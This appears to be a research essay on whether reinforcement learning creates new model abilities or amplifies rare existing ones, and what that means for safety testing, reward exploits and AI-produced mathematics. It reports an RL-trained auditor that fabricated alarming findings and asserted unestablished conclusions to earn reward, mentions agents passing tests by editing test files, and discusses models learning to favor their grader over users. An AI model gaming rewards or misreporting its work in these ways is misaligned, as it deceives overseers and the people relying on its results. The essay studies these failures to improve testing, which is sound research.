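Safety testing would be easier if training only reweighted strategies a model already had. Testers could sample an early checkpoint many times and assume that further training would not produce a dangerous ability that never appeared in the samples. This would often have worked for short training runs on single answers. The trained models that Yue and colleagues tested solved very few problems that their base models had not solved within 1,024 attempts.

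But on the Manufactoria puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts before training and solved nearly every puzzle afterward. A tester who had taken those failures as a limit on what the trained model could do would have greatly underestimated it.

One reason is that a training run may sample far more attempts than a tester does. The table compares 10,000 test samples with a run of 10 million attempts on similar tasks, assuming the behavior's rate doesn't change.

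| Rate of the behavior | Chance that 10,000 test samples miss it | Average number of appearances in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 10 |

A behavior that testers will almost certainly miss can appear often enough in training for the reward to reinforce it. If a behavior never appears in 10,000 test samples, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 0.03 percent. Under the ideal reweighting formula with β = 0.1, training could raise a rewarded behavior from 0.03 percent to 87 percent. Without a KL penalty, the formula gives no bound.

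Rarity may not delay a behavior much once training starts to reinforce it. Suppose each training step raises a behavior's odds by 10 percent. A behavior that starts at one in 1,000 reaches even odds after 73 steps, and one that starts at one in a million takes 145, only twice as long. The rarer behavior may still take a long time to appear at all before training can reinforce it.

A useful bound therefore also requires estimating how strongly training favors the behavior. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Testers could combine such measurements with samples from an early checkpoint. If reward strongly favors a behavior, even a very low starting rate would be concerning.

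Testing conditions can also invalidate the bound. An unsuitable harness can hide nearly everything a model can do, as the chat format did for the base Gemma-4-31B model on BFCL. Long tasks are also a problem, because a small gain in the reliability of each step can let a model usually complete a task it almost never completed before. On these tasks, testers would learn more by measuring individual steps, or by starting the model partway through, than by counting complete successes.

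Positive findings are easier to use. If an early checkpoint cheats once in 5,000 attempts and the cheating earns a reward, developers know what training is likely to amplify and can fix the reward before training further.

### Were exploits of the reward already there?

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for unwanted behavior. They first tried a reward that measured how concerning its findings were and a pass-or-fail reward on models with a hidden behavior planted in their instructions. The auditor learned exploits for both, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers intended. It manufactured alarming findings or stated conclusions it had not established.

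Language models often overstate what they have found, so training may have amplified a behavior the starting model already had. But an exploit that is common after training could have been common, rare or almost absent before it. To find out, researchers would have to give the starting model the same investigations and count how often it behaves the same way.

Rosu and Wang's method could help with this. They had a model summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 evaluation transcripts, grouped the summaries into 14 types, and tracked how the mix changed during training. If an exploit has its own type and that type appears at the first checkpoint, training has made an existing strategy more common. If the type appears only later, researchers can look for the exploit's parts in earlier transcripts. For instance, an agent that passes a test by editing the test file needs only ordinary file commands,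 even if it has never used them for that purpose.

Training may also make a model care about pleasing its grader in general. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by taking checkpoints from different points in a training run and using synthetic documents to teach them what the grader liked and what another authority, such as the user, liked. They then measured whose wishes each checkpoint favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate their result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce this tendency, though one replication on a different model can't overturn the original result. The replication also shows how published starting checkpoints let outsiders test such claims.

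### What can new mathematics show?

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 new mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods give. This means that no efficient method can do so unless a very large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She says that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike the codes that researchers in the field had used. The strategy was clearly new to mathematicians.

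It may not have been new to the model, however. Even if no mathematician knew a proof, the starting model might have produced it once in 10,000 attempts. As a small example, gpt-oss-120b set a record on Erdős' minimum overlap problem through sampling alone.

The same applies to new connections between fields. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős' unit distance conjecture, and Quanta Magazine reports that it drew on ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Pretraining exposes a model to both branches, so the starting model might have occasionally made the connection. It might equally have needed training to develop the idea into a full proof.

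Mathematics also makes rare successes unusually valuable, because a proof checker such as Lean can pick out one correct proof among many failures. If a model tried 1,000 open problems 1,000 times each, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success on each attempt, it would solve about ten of them. The published proofs would look the same if it could solve those ten reliably, so the failures matter as much as the successes. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI announced ten earlier results from Astra, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

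Open problems would be an excellent test of the dispute. If a model finished pretraining before anyone published a solution, it can't have memorized one, and a proof that passes Lean can't be a lucky guess. Researchers could choose the problems in advance and give the starting and trained models the same tools and amount of computation. If the starting model also found some of the proofs, those proofs would be within its feasible reach. If it found none in thousands of attempts while the trained model found them regularly, that would be very strong evidence of expansion.

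Such a test would take a lot of computing time. A thousand attempts of 88 hours each would take about ten years if one system ran them in sequence. A starting model may also be unable to work usefully for 88 hours without some preparation. Researchers would also need access to the checkpoints, which developers rarely release for their strongest models. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that complete post-training at the frontier is quickly becoming less accessible because of the resources it requires, so most outside researchers can't create comparable pairs of models themselves.
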